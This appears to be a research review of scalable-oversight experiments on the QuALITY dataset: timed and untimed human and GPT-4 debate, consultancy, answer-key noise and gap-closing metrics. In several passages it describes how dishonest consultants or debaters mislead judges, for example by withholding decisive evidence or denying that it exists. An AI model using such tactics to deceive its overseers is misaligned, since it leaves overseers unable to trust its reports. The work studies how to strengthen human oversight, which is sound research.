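Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the same kind of error in a set of photographs. Other researchers had built a new version of ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, choosing pictures partly by how many of about ten people accepted the label. The new pictures seemed slightly clearer than the old ones, with acceptance rates of 73 and 71 per cent. When Engstrom and colleagues showed every picture to 40 people, the rates were 81 per cent for the new pictures and 85 per cent for the old. They compare the mistake to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each.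 A few will land heads every time, and only more flips can distinguish them from two-headed coins.

Parrish and colleagues nearly repeated the test on QuALITY questions, keeping the correct answer and one wrong option for each. For some questions, they chose a wrong option that at least three of the five hurried readers had picked, so at most two had picked the right answer. With 90 seconds and only the text, judges now got 70.2 per cent of these questions right. For other questions, only the unhurried readers had singled out the wrong option as tempting, and judges got 62.5 per cent right. Parrish and colleagues had expected judges to do worse on the first group and had no convincing explanation for the result.

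Luck in the original votes probably explains part of the recovery, but the experiment can't show how much, because the judges also had twice as much time and only two options, which made both searching and guessing easier. Luck also doesn't explain why these questions came out easier than the others. The experiment does show that a question most readers get wrong when given 45 seconds may be quite manageable under another time limit that also looks severe.

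A researcher could get a closer estimate without new readers, because the released training and development data contain all five hurried answers to each question. Three of these answers, chosen at random, could be used to label the question, and the other two to measure accuracy. A label based on three votes would be noisier than the original, but accuracy would be measured on different readers from those who set the label.

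Using a single reader makes the problem worse. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a test of long-text understanding, had one reviewer try each question, with the option of searching the documents. If the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the writer had to revise the question. A reviewer with a 60 per cent chance of succeeding in that time would let the question through 40 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a majority vote of five such reviewers. At least one of three language models also had to get the question wrong, which provided a second check.

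The safest remedy in an oversight experiment is a control group of unassisted judges who answer the same HARD questions under the same time limit. The original votes can't replace this group. In the invented example, comparing assisted judges with those votes would show accuracy rising from 23 to 33 per cent even if the help was useless.

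## Untimed readers as the source of the right answers

Hurried readers missed about half of QuALITY's questions, but that shows a handicap only if the answer key is right. The key also comes from people, since it records the answers that most readers without a time limit chose. The second premise of the stand-in argument therefore depends on how accurate those votes were.

### From votes to labels

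Each untimed reader spent about 50 to 60 minutes on one text and all 20 of its questions, ten from each of two writers. Each text had three of these readers in the training data and five in the development and test data. The readers also said whether each question had a single best answer.

Pang and colleagues counted the question writer's own answer as one more vote and required a label to win more than half of the total. With three readers, a label needed three votes out of four, and with five readers it needed four out of six, so no answer could become the label unless most readers had chosen it. The label differs from the writer's answer for about 4 per cent of the questions. The researchers also dropped every question that most readers called ambiguous or unanswerable. They kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions, or 88.4 per cent.

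Some features of this procedure push readers towards agreement. A reader earned $6.50 for a text, plus 50 cents for each question where their answer and their verdict on its clarity matched the majority. These bonuses averaged $8.13, more than the basic fee. A reader torn between their own interpretation and the one most people would probably choose therefore had a financial reason to pick the popular one. If a reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40 per cent of a text's questions, the researchers assumed the reader had misunderstood something crucial and replaced their answers with someone else's. They were probably right in most cases, but the rule also removes careful readers with unusual interpretations.

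The 91.2 per cent accuracy of single unhurried readers is also somewhat inflated because their votes helped to set the labels. If two of three readers make the same mistake as the writer, the mistake becomes the label and both readers count as correct.

### New readers and old labels

To get an independent estimate, Pang and colleagues gave 20 of the texts, with 367 questions, to new readers whose votes didn't affect the labels. Three of them answered each question, and their majority vote matched the label on 93.5 per cent of all questions, 89.1 per cent of the HARD ones and 97.0 per cent of the rest. The vote differed from the label on about 18 of the 165 HARD questions and 6 of the other 202. With only 165 HARD questions, chance alone could move the HARD figure by about five points in either direction.

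When the two groups of readers disagree, we can't tell from that alone which group was wrong, and on some questions perhaps neither was. Pang and colleagues sorted 500 questions by the kind of reasoning they require. About 30 per cent of the HARD ones call for interpretation or an understanding of symbolism, compared with 25 per cent of the others. One question is how the reader thinks a character called Meredith feels about the rest of the crew, and two people can read the whole story carefully and still disagree about the answer.

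Wrong labels are probably also more common among the HARD questions. When a label is wrong, hurried readers who find the right answer are marked wrong, so the question is more likely to be classed as HARD. Half of the dataset is HARD, so if nearly all mislabelled questions were HARD, an error rate of 4 per cent in the whole dataset would become about 8 per cent among the HARD questions. Oversight experimenters choose HARD questions to make sure that the time limit lowers accuracy, but the answer key for those questions is probably less reliable.

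Adding more voters would help only up to a point. If readers' mistakes were independent, a majority of three readers who are each right 91.2 per cent of the time would be right almost 98 per cent of the time. The new readers' vote was much less accurate than that. Single new readers may have been less accurate than 91.2 per cent, given how that figure was obtained, but it also seems likely that careful readers tend to get the same questions wrong.

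### What the debaters thought of the key

Michael and colleagues used a stricter filter, taking only the HARD questions about Gutenberg stories for which every untimed reader had chosen the labelled answer. This gives limited protection against disputed labels, because most of their questions came from the training data, where each question had three readers. An answer that only 80 per cent of careful readers would choose still gets all three votes about half the time.

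Their debaters had the full story in front of them, and after each debate they rated whether the official answer was actually correct. They called it totally ambiguous or arguable in 10 per cent of ratings and gave it one of the two lowest scores in another 3 per cent. Counting each ambiguous case as a coin flip, Michael and colleagues estimated that judges could agree with the key at most about 92.5 per cent of the time. (The rounded percentages give 92.)

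The researchers say the real ceiling may be higher than 92.5 per cent, because people can often guess the intended answer even when they think it is wrong. Their analysis of the judges' mistakes supports this. Judges chose the wrong answer in 24 of the 154 debates between people, and the researchers attributed three of these errors to a bad question, one with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong official answer. If the ceiling were 92.5 per cent, we would expect faulty labels to cause 11 or 12 errors. Some of these may be listed under other causes, such as questions that depend on slight differences in meaning. But judges probably also chose the official answer in many cases where the debaters doubted it.

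The rules encouraged judges to think about the question writer. Judges had to work out which answer the writer had marked as correct, and the researchers explained to everyone how the questions had been produced. Michael and colleagues point out that when a question is faulty, the judge ends up predicting what the writer had in mind and what mistakes the writer might have made. Suppose a question asks why the captain abandoned his ship, when in the story the crew threw him overboard. A judge who learns this from the debate can't reject the question. The best the judge can do is imagine a writer who misread that scene and pick the answer that writer would have marked as correct.

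Guessing what the question writer meant is a useful skill in an exam, but an overseer of a deployed system has no question writer to second-guess. Michael and colleagues note that the right reading of an ambiguous question from a real user depends on the user's own situation, goals and reasons for asking. The debaters might have to ask about these before committing to an answer, and a malicious debater could talk the user into a framing that leads to a harmful answer, but a fixed answer key can't test any of this.

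### The share of the gap closed

A natural way to express the result of an oversight experiment is the share of the gap closed, the judge's gain from assistance divided by the distance between the unassisted judge and a reference:

share = (assisted − unassisted) ÷ (reference − unassisted)

The choice of reference makes a large difference. Imagine judges who are right 50 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with help:

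| Reference | Agreement with the labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect match with the key | 100% | 50% |
| Vote of three new readers, all questions | 93.5% | 57% |
| One of the original unhurried readers | 91.2% | 61% |
| Vote of three new readers, HARD questions | 89.1% | 64% |

If a single new reader matched the key on only 80 per cent of HARD questions, the share would be 83 per cent. The same 25-point gain can look like half a success or a nearly complete one. An experimenter who uses HARD questions should at least measure the reference on HARD questions too. Whether to use one reader or a vote depends on the purpose. A single unhurried reader shows how much accuracy a single judge lost to the time limit, while a vote gives a better estimate of the right answer, though it is a little unfair to expect one judge to match three people.

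Wrong labels distort this ratio less than one might expect, provided that the experimenter measures the reference against the same labels. If 7.5 per cent of the labels on two-option questions are wrong, independently of how people answer, a judge who improves from 60 to 80 per cent will appear to improve from 58.5 to 75.5, because some right answers count as wrong and some wrong ones as right. A flawless reader will appear to score 92.5. The judge therefore appears to close 17 of the 34 points between 58.5 and 92.5, or 50 per cent, which is also the true share. Measured against a reference of 100 per cent, the share would be 41 per cent. The choice of reference also affects the result for Michael and colleagues' debates between people, where judges started near 50 per cent and reached 84. They closed 68 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, but 80 per cent of the gap to the estimated ceiling.

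The errors no longer cancel out if judges make the same mistakes as the readers who set the labels. If most untimed readers misread a passage in the same way, their misreading becomes the official answer. A debater then raises the judge's score by repeating the misreading and lowers the score by exposing it.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) use a very similar ratio called performance gap recovered. They train a small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. The ratio divides the strong model's gain over its weak teacher by the gap between the teacher and a ceiling, which is the same strong model trained on correct labels. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80 per cent with a training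 method that reinforced the strong model's own confident answers. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same formula.

An 80 per cent recovery in Burns and colleagues' experiments means something different from closing 80 per cent of the gap in a timed experiment. Their ceiling is what the student can do, so the ratio measures how much of a strong model's ability weak supervision can draw out. In a timed experiment, the ceiling is what the supervisor could do with more time. The student's ceiling can rise as models improve, whereas an unhurried reader stays about as good as before. But Burns and colleagues' method also needs correct labels to train the ceiling model and to score all three models, and they acknowledge that nobody will have such labels for tasks people can't evaluate.

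### An ordinary reader at the top

In QuALITY, the people who set the labels had the same qualifications as the people who failed under the time limit, and differed only in having an hour. None of them was comparable to the clinicians in Cotra's medical example. If a method closes the whole gap, it has brought a hurried person up to the level of an ordinary careful one. That would be worthwhile, but it would not be direct evidence that the method can raise anyone above that level.

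The design couldn't even detect such a rise. Suppose a model notices that a story's narrator is lying, which all the untimed readers missed, and convinces the judge with well-chosen quotations. The judge now understands the story better than the people who wrote the answer key, but is marked wrong. If only a few questions are like this, the effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary label errors. It would matter more with a model that reads better than people do, which is the case the experiments are supposed to prepare for.

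### Models at the label ceiling

Models now score about as well as untimed readers. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) gave the November 2024 version of GPT-4o the complete texts, and it answered 91.2 per cent of the 2,086 development questions correctly. This matches the accuracy of a single untimed reader and is about two points below the vote of three new readers. *PEEK* (2026), a paper on helping AI agents navigate long documents, describes QuALITY as too short and simple for its purposes and reports that even small models score above 70 per cent.

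Much stronger models than GPT-4o have appeared since and may well score higher. But above about 93 per cent, a higher score could mean either that the model reads better than the people who set the labels or that it is better at predicting what they would choose. To find out which, someone would have to show unhurried readers the evidence for both answers on the questions where the model and the label disagree.

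The model has therefore moved from the middle of the sandwich to the level of the people who check the judges. A hurried reader who copied GPT-4o's answers would go from about 48 to 91 per cent accuracy and close roughly 95 per cent of the gap to the three-reader vote without supervising anything. When the model is this good and does its best, closing most of the gap is evidence only that people are willing to take its advice.

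Experimenters can still use the questions if they deliberately make the helper untrustworthy, as in consultancy or debate, so that the judge can't succeed by deferring to it. They can also use longer or harder texts, but an hour of an ordinary reader's time may no longer be enough to produce a good answer key.

### Stories the model may remember

Most of QuALITY's stories are freely available online, and Michael and colleagues think it likely that they were in GPT-4's training data. The questions and labels in the training and development sets are also public. This is harmless for a model that plays the debater or helper, since it is meant to have access to the story. But a model that plays the judge may have memorized a story the experimenter is hiding from it, which would make the information gap smaller than it looks.

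In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested how much models knew about the QuALITY texts by asking 4,609 questions and giving only the title and author of each text. GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent, GPT-3.5 44.8 per cent and the small open model Llama 3 8B 39.5 per cent. With the text in view, GPT-4 scored 86.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues concluded that the texts were obscure enough to use for teaching a model unfamiliar material.

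The result is less reassuring for an oversight experiment. A 35-point improvement shows that GPT-4 couldn't do the task from memory alone, but it may still have remembered something. Pang and colleagues' best model had already scored 43.3 per cent without the texts. GPT-4 scored eight points higher, which could be due to memory or better guessing, and the test can't separate the two.

Training on the stories alone may not help a model much. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on the raw texts, its score on the questions fell slightly. They then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens of short pieces on how the people, places and ideas in each text relate to each other. After training on these, Llama's score when it answered without the texts rose from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent, a result that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also reports. Yang and colleagues published this material,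 so developers may since have trained other models on a great deal of commentary about these stories, intentionally or not.

Some researchers still treat the texts as new to current models. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) uses QuALITY as an example of knowledge that was not in the original training of models, including the open model families Qwen3 and Olmo 3. This working assumption may be reasonable for small models, but extending it to the largest ones without a test would be risky.

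The simplest way to test for prior knowledge is to ask the judge before the experiment begins. Carro and colleagues compared judges' answers after a debate with what the same judges had believed beforehand, so that neither a model's training data nor a person's existing knowledge would count as a benefit of debate. But a debate might still remind a model judge of a story it couldn't recall unprompted. Using stories written after the model was trained would rule that out, but would require new questions and new untimed readers. Pang and colleagues paid about $9.10 per question, including the questions they discarded.

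## Debates judged against the clock

In 2022, a group at New York University used QuALITY questions to test whether debate can help a hurried reader answer more like an unhurried one. They ran two studies in which judges could consult the whole story, but only briefly. The debaters' arguments did not make the judges more accurate in either study.

### Ninety seconds with two arguments

In the first study, from April 2022, Parrish and colleagues used people as debaters, since the language models of the time handled long texts poorly. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could run to 500 characters and included one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. For every pilot judge they persuaded, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents if their answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are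 harder to defend. If judges are right about 70 per cent of the time, an argument for a wrong answer earns about twice as much on average as one for a correct answer, so writers had good reason to make wrong answers persuasive.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had passed a short reading test. For each question, the procedure was as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two options for as long as they like.
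2. They start a 90-second timer, which brings up the story and any help. Clicking a quotation jumps to its place in the story.
3. They can answer at any moment. When the timer runs out, the story and the help disappear, and the judge has 30 more seconds to choose.
4. They learn immediately whether they were right.

Judges rotated through three conditions, seeing the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both sides' quotations and arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice.

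Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. The exact figures are available for three groups of questions, which differ in who had found the wrong option tempting when Pang and colleagues built the dataset:

| Readers tempted by the wrong option | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and unhurried (about half of the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
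| Hurried only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

If the two smaller groups were equally large, the overall averages were about 67, 73 and 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

The quotations are part of the debate too, since each side picked the passages that suited its case. Judges who saw everything the debaters produced did one to five points better than judges who had only the story. The null result applies to the debaters' prose, which didn't help judges beyond the quotations the debaters had selected.

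Most judges probably didn't read the arguments closely. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at a brisk pace, but the median time per question rose only from 54 seconds with quotations alone to 57 seconds with quotations and arguments. Judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them, or read them instead of the story.

Every ten extra words in an argument also made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Every extra quotation added 4.2 points when judges also saw the arguments and 2.8 when they didn't. Arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so judges couldn't use length to tell which answer was correct.

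### One minute or two

Before the main study, Parrish and colleagues tested different time limits on a separate group of 55 judges. In the first round, judges had 60 seconds. Several said this was too little time to read the arguments, so in the second round the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions. In the third round they compared 90 seconds with 120.

Changing the time limit made almost no difference to accuracy. Parrish and colleagues write in the main text that judges tended to do slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90. In an appendix, however, they describe accuracy as rising with longer limits, most clearly for judges who had only the story. The two descriptions are compatible if most of the rise came between 60 and 90 seconds.

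The researchers never used 60 and 120 seconds in the same round, so a comparison between those two limits also reflects practice by the judges and by the writers, who received feedback between rounds. Comparisons within a round are less affected by practice, but the limits differ by only 30 seconds.

These limits also span a narrow range. Even in two minutes, judges can read only about 8 per cent of an average text, so they have to search for the answer under every limit. A second minute of searching may add little if the first few searches have failed. The pilot can't show what would happen if judges had ten minutes and could read a good part of the story.

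### When a limit binds

A time limit binds if the judge would have carried on without it. In the main study, judges took a median of 69 seconds to answer with the story alone, 54 with quotations, and 57 with quotations and arguments. More than half of the answers came at least 20 seconds before the limit, and at least 30 seconds before it in the two conditions with help. The limit didn't bind these judgments in that sense, which helps explain why changing it by 30 seconds had so little effect.

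The time limit may still have affected how judges worked, because a limit can rule out careful reading even for those who never reach it. Someone with 90 seconds will search for a name instead of starting on page one, read the paragraph around it, and stop once they have found something or run out of ideas. Parrish and colleagues suggest that judges may have rushed as much with 120 seconds as with 60.

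The pay gave judges a further reason to stop. They received 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so a judge who took 57 seconds and was right 71 per cent of the time earned about 43 cents. If another question was always waiting, ten more seconds on the current one cost seven to eight cents in lost earnings, which was worthwhile only if the extra time raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 19 percentage points. (That threshold is somewhat lower if one counts the time spent on the question before the timer started.) A blind guess earned 35 cents on average. The researchers excluded judges who did badly on catch questions, which discouraged pure guessing but didn't make a second search worthwhile.

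Pay by the question is only part of the explanation. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour and set no countdown. Even so, judges had decided after a single round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong. The researchers suspect that the effort of judging another round was itself a deterrent. People seem to set their own limit on how long they spend on such a task, and an official limit matters only when it is shorter.

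Judges who spent longer on the questions in the first New York study weren't more accurate on average. But this compares different people, and a slow judge may be a careful reader or just a slow one, so the result doesn't show that extra time is useless. To measure the effect of extra time, an experimenter would have to assign it at random and make sure judges used it, for instance by locking the answer buttons until the time was up.

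If the time limit represents an overseer who is short of time, early stopping is realistic, since reviewers paid per item are also tempted to stop early. It is more of a problem if the limit stands in for a gap in ability. Many of these judges might have done better by trying a little harder, which an overseer who lacks ability can't do. Their handicap was partly a lack of effort, and its size depended on their pay.

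The treatment of unfinished answers also matters more when participants run out of time. Parrish and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a simulated court review in which participants had up to ten minutes per case, a limit based on pilot averages, although court staff typically take about four. If time ran out, the software marked every unchecked requirement as satisfied. Under that rule, a tighter limit would have made verdicts more lenient as well as less accurate.

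### Five minutes and a reply

In the first study, each writer argued for one option without responding to the other side, which leaves out much of what people usually mean by debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022) added a second round, in which new writers received the existing arguments and wrote a counter-argument to one of them.

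The researchers also chose the judges and the time limit more carefully. They hired 32 freelancers for a pilot, in which the judges gave one verdict after the opening round and another after the replies, with no time limit and no access to the story. The judges then saw the story for up to five minutes before giving a third verdict. The 16 who did best with the story went on to the main experiment. In the pilot, their median times were 73 seconds for the first verdict, 56 for the second and 117 for the third. A quarter of their first verdicts took longer than 101 seconds, and a quarter of their third took longer than 195. These two figures add up to almost five minutes, which became the limit for each judgment in the main experiment.

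Parrish and colleagues set a limit that they expected most judges not to reach. Half of the pilot judgments with the story took less than two minutes, far too little time to read it. These judges acted differently from the untimed readers mostly because they chose to stop.

In the main experiment, judges had access to the story throughout. In one condition they also saw the quotations, as before, and in the other they saw the quotations, arguments and counter-arguments. Judges made one judgment after the opening round and another after the replies. There was no condition with the story alone, because the first study had already shown that quotations help.

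Judges answered on a seven-point slider and could abstain by leaving it in the middle. At first, the payments favoured abstaining only if a judge was less than 60 per cent sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and some said they didn't like to appear indecisive. The researchers then raised the threshold to 75 per cent and told judges that abstaining was far better than a wrong answer.

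| Incentive to abstain | Help besides the story | Judgment | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Quotations | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Weak | Quotations | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Weak | Quotations and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Weak | Quotations and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
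| Strong | Quotations | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Strong | Quotations | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Strong | Quotations and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Strong | Quotations and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

With the weak incentive, judges who saw arguments were right slightly less often and confidently wrong more often. With the strong incentive, the difference in accuracy on the questions they answered disappeared. None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The degrees of freedom in one test imply that it included only 13 judges, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit or harm of a few points.

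By abstaining, the judges lost more correct answers than wrong ones. On the first judgment with arguments, wrong answers fell by about 7 points under the stronger incentive and correct ones by 12. With quotations alone, wrong answers fell by 3 points and correct ones by 12. Perhaps the arguments had led some judges to wrong answers that they held only weakly and dropped once mistakes cost more. But the stronger incentive always came later in the experiment, when judges had more practice, so the payments may not explain the whole change.

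### Why the arguments added nothing

Too little reading time may explain part of the first result. In the second study's pilot, good judges with no time limit needed a median of 73 seconds for the opening material alone, and some of them saw only quotations. The median judge in the first study spent 57 seconds on the arguments, quotations and story together, so many judges there can't have read the arguments properly. But lack of reading time can't be the whole explanation, because the second study allowed five minutes per judgment and the arguments still didn't help.

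Judges may also have learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters, as Michael and colleagues suspect. They later got a positive result for debate by hiding the story. Elasky and colleagues similarly conclude from the literature that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. The large benefit of quotations in the first study fits this account, since a judge who can click on the relevant paragraph and read around it may not need anyone to explain it.

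However, arguments can make judges worse even when there is no text to skim. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hid the story from a model judge and varied what the debaters could send. The judge did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues attribute this to free prose, which they say makes a wrong answer easier to defend. Judges in the New York studies also did slightly better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Access to the text can't explain the result in Khan and colleagues' experiment, because the judge never saw the story, though a model judge may react to prose differently from a person.

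The choice of baseline also matters. Carro and colleagues found that debates helped laypeople even though the judges only read a finished transcript and couldn't ask questions. But they compared people's answers before and after the debate, so the gain includes whatever people learned from the facts the debaters mentioned. The closest comparison in the first New York study is between the story alone and the full set of help, and there the debate material helped a little. By that standard, debate didn't plainly fail in the first study. The second study had no story-only condition, so it can't be judged this way.

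Judges' distrust of the arguments does not fully explain why the first study found no benefit from them. In a survey of 91 judges after the study, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after being misled, and 19 gave unclear answers. It is sensible to ignore a source that is wrong half of the time, but doing so makes any benefit harder to detect. Still, if a quarter of judges ignored the arguments and the rest gained eight points from them, the average would have risen by six points. Judges who reported reading the arguments also did no better with them than judges who reported ignoring them, whereas those who reported reading the quotations were significantly more accurate.

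The second study tested whether replies would help. Parrish and colleagues read all the arguments for four stories and judged that 90 per cent of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85 per cent of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the other side. They rated the quality of each type of argument above 7 out of 10 on average. With the weak incentive, accuracy didn't rise after judges had read the replies. With the strong incentive, it rose by about four points, but it also rose by more than three for judges who saw no arguments, so the replies added almost nothing.

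Later experiments with model judges had similar results. Khan and colleagues' judges performed best after one or two rounds, and Elasky and colleagues saw no measurable change when they removed the rebuttals. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate with one turn and with two.

The kind of question may also matter. Parrish and colleagues noticed that when one answer was plainly false, its defenders were at a disadvantage because they had to lie or take facts out of context. When a question asked about something like a story's mood, both sides could make a respectable case. The researchers suspect that such questions make this kind of reading test especially hard for debate, because the wrong answer is often defensible but less complete than the right one.

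Michael and colleagues offer another explanation, which the second study didn't test. The writers in that study knew the exchange would end after one reply, so no one would answer a false claim in a counter-argument. In Michael and colleagues' own debates, the judge could always call for another round, so a debater who lied had to expect a challenge. Their judges could also question the debaters. The questions may not be important, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate with and without them, but those debates always lasted three rounds, so they don't show the effect of leaving the length open.

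The self-play experiments give some reason to think that expecting an opponent changes what debaters write. In the one-turn version, judges always saw two opening arguments and no replies, but they were more accurate when the models had trained against an opponent than when they had trained as separate consultants. Researchers could try the same with people and a time limit. They would tell half the writers that the judge may demand further rounds and the other half that there will be none, then show every judge only the opening arguments. The judges would have the same time, stories and amount to read, so any difference in accuracy would come from what the writers expected.

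## Hiding the text instead of limiting the time

The third premise of the stand-in argument is that a judge short of time depends on help the way an outmatched overseer would. But the judges in the timed debate studies may have skimmed the story instead of listening to the debaters. Michael and colleagues prevented this by never showing judges the story, and they let judges take as much time as they wanted.

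Hiding the text makes judges depend on the debaters. The stories are science fiction, so general knowledge helps little, and judges began 91 per cent of the debates with 45 to 55 per cent confidence in each answer. By contrast, the hurried judges in the first timed study were right about two thirds of the time with the story alone. Michael and colleagues also argue that a judge without the text is closer to someone judging systems that know far more than they do.

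### Debate without the story

Nineteen people acted as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. A debate went like this:

1. The judge reads the question and two options, and gives each option a probability.
2. Two debaters who have read the story write opening statements at the same time. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotations. The software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge can trust them.
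3. The judge updates the probabilities, comments or asks questions, and either ends the debate or requests another round.
4. When the debate is over, everyone learns the official answer.

In consultancy, the single adviser could write as much per round as two debaters together. Michael and colleagues also ran both procedures with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. The judges were always people. The 413 sessions came out as follows:

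| Who argued | Sessions | Judges correct | Average rounds | Information per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

The information figure measures how far a round moved the judge towards the right answer. A judge who went from 50 per cent confidence in that answer to certainty would have gained one bit.

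Debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points with human debaters (p = 0.04), but there was no detectable difference with GPT-4. The human result is not very secure. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the two conditions had a different mix of people with different amounts of practice. When they allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.049.

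The debates between people revealed 3.5 per cent of the story on average, about 970 characters or one long paragraph. A judge with 90 seconds to read the story could read a little more than that, but would first have to find the right paragraph, which the human debaters did for their judges.

A dishonest consultant could also exploit the judge's dependence. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had kept the decisive evidence from them. In feedback sessions, participants advised judges to ask for the lines around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned. They advised dishonest consultants to reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. A judge with the text but little time could have checked that reply with a keyword search.

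### A price for each round

The timed studies capped the judge's time. Michael and colleagues instead charged the judge for every extra round, using this score:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops after the first round scores 0 if certain of the correct answer, −1 if split 50–50, and about −4.3 if they gave the correct answer only a 5 per cent chance. Judges score best on average by reporting their honest probabilities.

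Under a cap, judges lose nothing by using more time until it runs out. A penalty for each round lets them spend more time on the questions where another round is likely to help. Suppose an undecided judge expects one more round to leave them justifiably 63 per cent sure of one answer or the other. Their expected score rises from −1 to about −0.95, which just offsets a penalty of 0.05. For a judge who is already 90 per cent sure, a justified rise to 92 per cent adds about 0.07 to the expected score, so even this small improvement outweighs the penalty. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 with the second case in mind.

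Judges lost points for using more rounds, but they could think about one pair of speeches for an hour without losing any. The score affected only their place on a leaderboard, not their pay. Another round required more reading as well as the loss of points.

By the researchers' own measure, an average round of debate between people gained judges more points than the penalty for it took away, and an average round in the other conditions did not. In those conditions, judges would have scored better by answering 50–50 at the start. The penalty explains only part of this shortfall. It was at most 0.2 points for four rounds of consultancy, and without it the average score with human consultants would still have been slightly below −1. These judges were right 74 per cent of the time, so they must have lost the remaining points through confident mistakes. A count of right answers does not show this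 overconfidence, which would matter to anyone who planned to act on the judge's confidence.

### What else changed

Debate failed in the timed studies and succeeded without a time limit in the study by Michael and colleagues, but the time limit may not explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they changed much more than the judge's handicap. Their debates had no fixed length, and judges could question the debaters. The debaters were also more skilled, and most had competed in debating for at least a year.

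The questions and the extra rounds probably explain little of the difference, because they mattered little in later experiments. Kenton and colleagues, for example, cut their debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect on model judges. Human judges may gain more from extra rounds, since some of their mistakes came from stopping after one.

There is better evidence that skill matters. The GPT-4 sessions used the same kind of hidden story and the same charge per round, yet debate had no advantage over consultancy, so hiding the text was not enough to make debate better. The two GPT-4 debaters together quoted only 127 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the human debaters, and about a third of GPT-4's quotation was repetition. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the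 wrong answer, but only 74 per cent of the time when it defended the right one.

The judges also had training that the crowdworkers in the first timed study lacked. They had defended wrong answers themselves, knew the tricks for doing so, and met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

The difference in comparison conditions may matter most. The timed studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has both sides' quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed debaters help more than a single consultant. They had no group that saw only quotations. Such a group might have done at least as well, as the model judge did in Khan and colleagues' experiment, so the debaters' prose may have added as little in this study as in the timed ones.

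The contrast shows that people can reach accurate verdicts from a small part of a text when skilled opponents select it, but not that the time limit stopped the earlier arguments from helping. To test this, an experimenter could show the same finished debates to four groups. Two groups could search the story for 90 seconds, and two could not see it. In each pair, one group would have 90 seconds to read the debaters' material and the other would have unlimited time. Some judges in every group would see only the quotations, without the arguments. If the arguments helped only the judges who couldn't see the story, skimming would be the likely reason for the earlier failure. If they helped only the judges with unlimited reading time, the likely reason would be the time limit.

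### Stronger debaters, human and model judges

Khan and colleagues also hid the story, but made language models into stronger debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Software again marked the genuine quotations. In the main test, 21 people judged sessions on 47 questions.

| Judge | No help, no story | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
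|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

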